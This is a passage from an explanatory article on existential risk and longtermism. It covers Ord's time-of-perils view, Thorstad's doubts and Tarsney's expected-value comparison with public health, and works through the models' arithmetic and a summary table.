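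He calls a risk of one in six a century "unsustainable" and concludes that the period will last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. This shows that the period must end, but not which outcome is more likely. At that rate, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years. If people are still alive in several thousand years, the risk will almost certainly have fallen, but that doesn't make a fall likely.

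Ord has other reasons for hope. People cause the greatest risks, so people can reduce them. *What is existential security* also quotes him as saying that knowledge and institutions built now can reduce many later risks, and that there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. The risk would not have to reach zero. A steady risk of 1% a century would give humanity 100 more centuries on average, but if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. According to the online entry *Time of perils*, Shulman likewise expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.

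### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks these hopes are too vague to justify expecting such a large fall. Ord wants humanity to become wiser, for example by becoming more united and patient. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people such a country's government serves by at most twenty. That might make preventing extinction up to twenty times as important to that government, which is far less than the argument needs. Citizens' assemblies and officials who speak for future generations could make governments more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

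In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this would make the risk of extinction rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but he objects that the main risks come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the expense to others.

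Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about one in ten thousand a century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars without much difficulty. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but humanity probably won't have them for thousands of years.

### Whether safe AI would end the danger

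Thorstad leaves aside whether AI will end the dangerous period, because he thinks the question is too large for his paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, points out that the danger from superintelligence may not recur every century. If it can be built, humanity either survives the transition or doesn't, and afterwards that danger is over.

Surviving the danger from AI is worth less than one might expect unless AI also removes the other dangers. Ord attributes about ten percentage points of his one-in-six estimate to AI. If that danger passed and a risk of about 7% a century remained, humanity could expect to last only about 14 centuries. For survival to be worth something like 200v, a safe superintelligence would also have to prevent engineered pandemics, nuclear wars and dangers from later inventions. It might be able to, and Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra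 Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, thinks there is a real chance that very advanced AI would almost eliminate the possibility of extinction for billions of years.

But an AI that could do this would need lasting power over every laboratory and army. If it served a tyrant, it might make humanity safe from extinction and still ruin its future, which is why Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. On this argument, it also matters how people avoid an AI disaster. A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave humanity to face all the other dangers without its help, whereas a delay that ended in a safe system could remove them. A reader of the post by Bentham's Bulldog added that the case for prevention then depends on the claim that one dangerous technology, handled well, can protect us from all the rest. People who don't expect superintelligence, the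 reader said, have no reason to accept that claim.

### How small a chance would be enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies to Thorstad that the fall in risk need not be probable. He argues that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad's own model supports the arithmetic. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it will stay at 20%, the two-point cut is worth

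0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v,

which is 21 times its value if the risk is certain to stay the same. Even a chance of one in 2,000 would double that value. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that Thorstad's objections might make prevention a hundred times less valuable, but that this matters little when the future could contain 10^52 people, a much larger estimate than the 10^23 that Barnett cites.

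Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) answers both of them. He says that the highest estimates of the value of prevention often combine several strong claims: that the risk is now very high, that it will fall within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of its present level, and that it will stay there for a million or even a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that the combination has a probability anywhere near 1%, or even near 10^−15. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and nobody should give that one a 1% chance. He adds that defenders of the long-term case respond to each new doubt by assigning a small probability of this kind, and that each one reduces the expected value further.

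In the comments, Yetter-Chappell answered that a temporary period of danger is far more credible than endless carols. He also pointed out that Thorstad had called the arguments for such a period inconclusive in his original paper, and that this is not enough to rule out a 1% chance of it.

Yetter-Chappell has the stronger argument about a modest fall in risk. Low risk has a precedent, because humanity has survived about 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been even 0.1% a century, humanity's chance of lasting that long would have been about 5%. This evidence is weakened by the fact that only survivors can examine the record, and those centuries came before anyone could build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus, but it still makes a return to lower risk believable. However, a fall to 1% would make the two-point cut worth only 2v, and Thorstad is right that justifying the far larger values requires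 evidence that the risk would become extremely low and stay there.

### Tarsney's comparison with public health

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses similar reasoning in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. It could pay for public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could go towards reducing existential risk.

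He deliberately assumes that the second option achieves very little. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours that people would work in that time, so it raises the chance by 0.01 × 20,000/10^16, or 2 × 10^−14.

Later events may then erase even this effect. A catastrophe might destroy humanity after the donor had helped to save it. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. Either way, it would no longer matter whether humanity had survived the first thousand years. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the probability that the donor's effect lasts for t years is e^(−rt).

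Suppose humanity stays on Earth and continues to enjoy six billion years of healthy life each year. Adding up the later years gives the donation an expected value of roughly

2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 / r = 0.00012/r

years of healthy life. This is more than the 10,000 years from public health only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one such event in 83 million years. The requirement is much less strict if humanity begins to settle the stars in a thousand years. Tarsney assumes that it would spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The donation then does better than public health if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. A steady extinction risk of 20% a century is more than sixteen times that rate.

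These thresholds are strict mainly because Tarsney assumes that the donation has a tiny effect. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and an Earth-bound civilization produced a hundred times as much value as today's, the donation would do better even with a 45% chance of such an event every century.

Nobody knows the true rate, so Tarsney also considers how much the donation is worth if favourable conditions have only a small probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million a year. The donation is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers will use the energy of whole stars to run happy simulated minds, it is worth at least 158 billion times as much. But nearly all of that value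 depends on all three conditions holding, which has a probability of one in a trillion on these figures, and the chance that the donation saves humanity in the first place is also minute.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if we maximize expected value whatever the odds, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. He finds the case much harder to make if humanity never leaves the Earth. He also suggests caring more about the next thousands or millions of years than about the next billions. If events that erase the effects of our actions happen once every 100,000 years on average, 99% of the donation's value comes within about a million years.

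### Steady risk and a fixed distant end

The date at which the Sun or the stars make life impossible has little effect on these results. In Tarsney's model, raising the limit for an Earth-bound humanity from 500 million years to 5 billion makes almost no difference unless r is below about one in a hundred million per year.

The same is true in Thorstad's model. A limit of a billion years leaves ten million centuries. If humanity must end after T centuries, the value of its future becomes

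v(1 − r)/r × [1 − (1 − r)^T],

where (1 − r)^T is the chance that humanity reaches the limit. With a risk of 20% a century and T at ten million, that chance is practically zero, so the limit takes away almost nothing. This is also true at 0.01% a century, because humanity would last 10,000 centuries on average and would almost certainly end long before the limit. The table compares the three cases, all with a 20% risk this century.

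| What happens after this century | Average length of humanity's future if it survives this century, counting this one | Value of a two-point cut now |
|---|---|---|
| A steady risk of 20% a century | 5 centuries | 0.1v |
| A steady risk of 0.01% a century | 10,000 centuries | 200v |
| No risk until a certain end in a billion years | 10 million centuries | 200,000v |

A certain end in a billion years hardly reduces the value of surviving this century, but a 20% risk of extinction in every century reduces it greatly, even though humanity ends in both cases. To argue that humanity's eventual end weakens the case for preventing extinction now, critics need to show that other dangers will remain high for many centuries. People would create most of those dangers, so later generations could reduce them.
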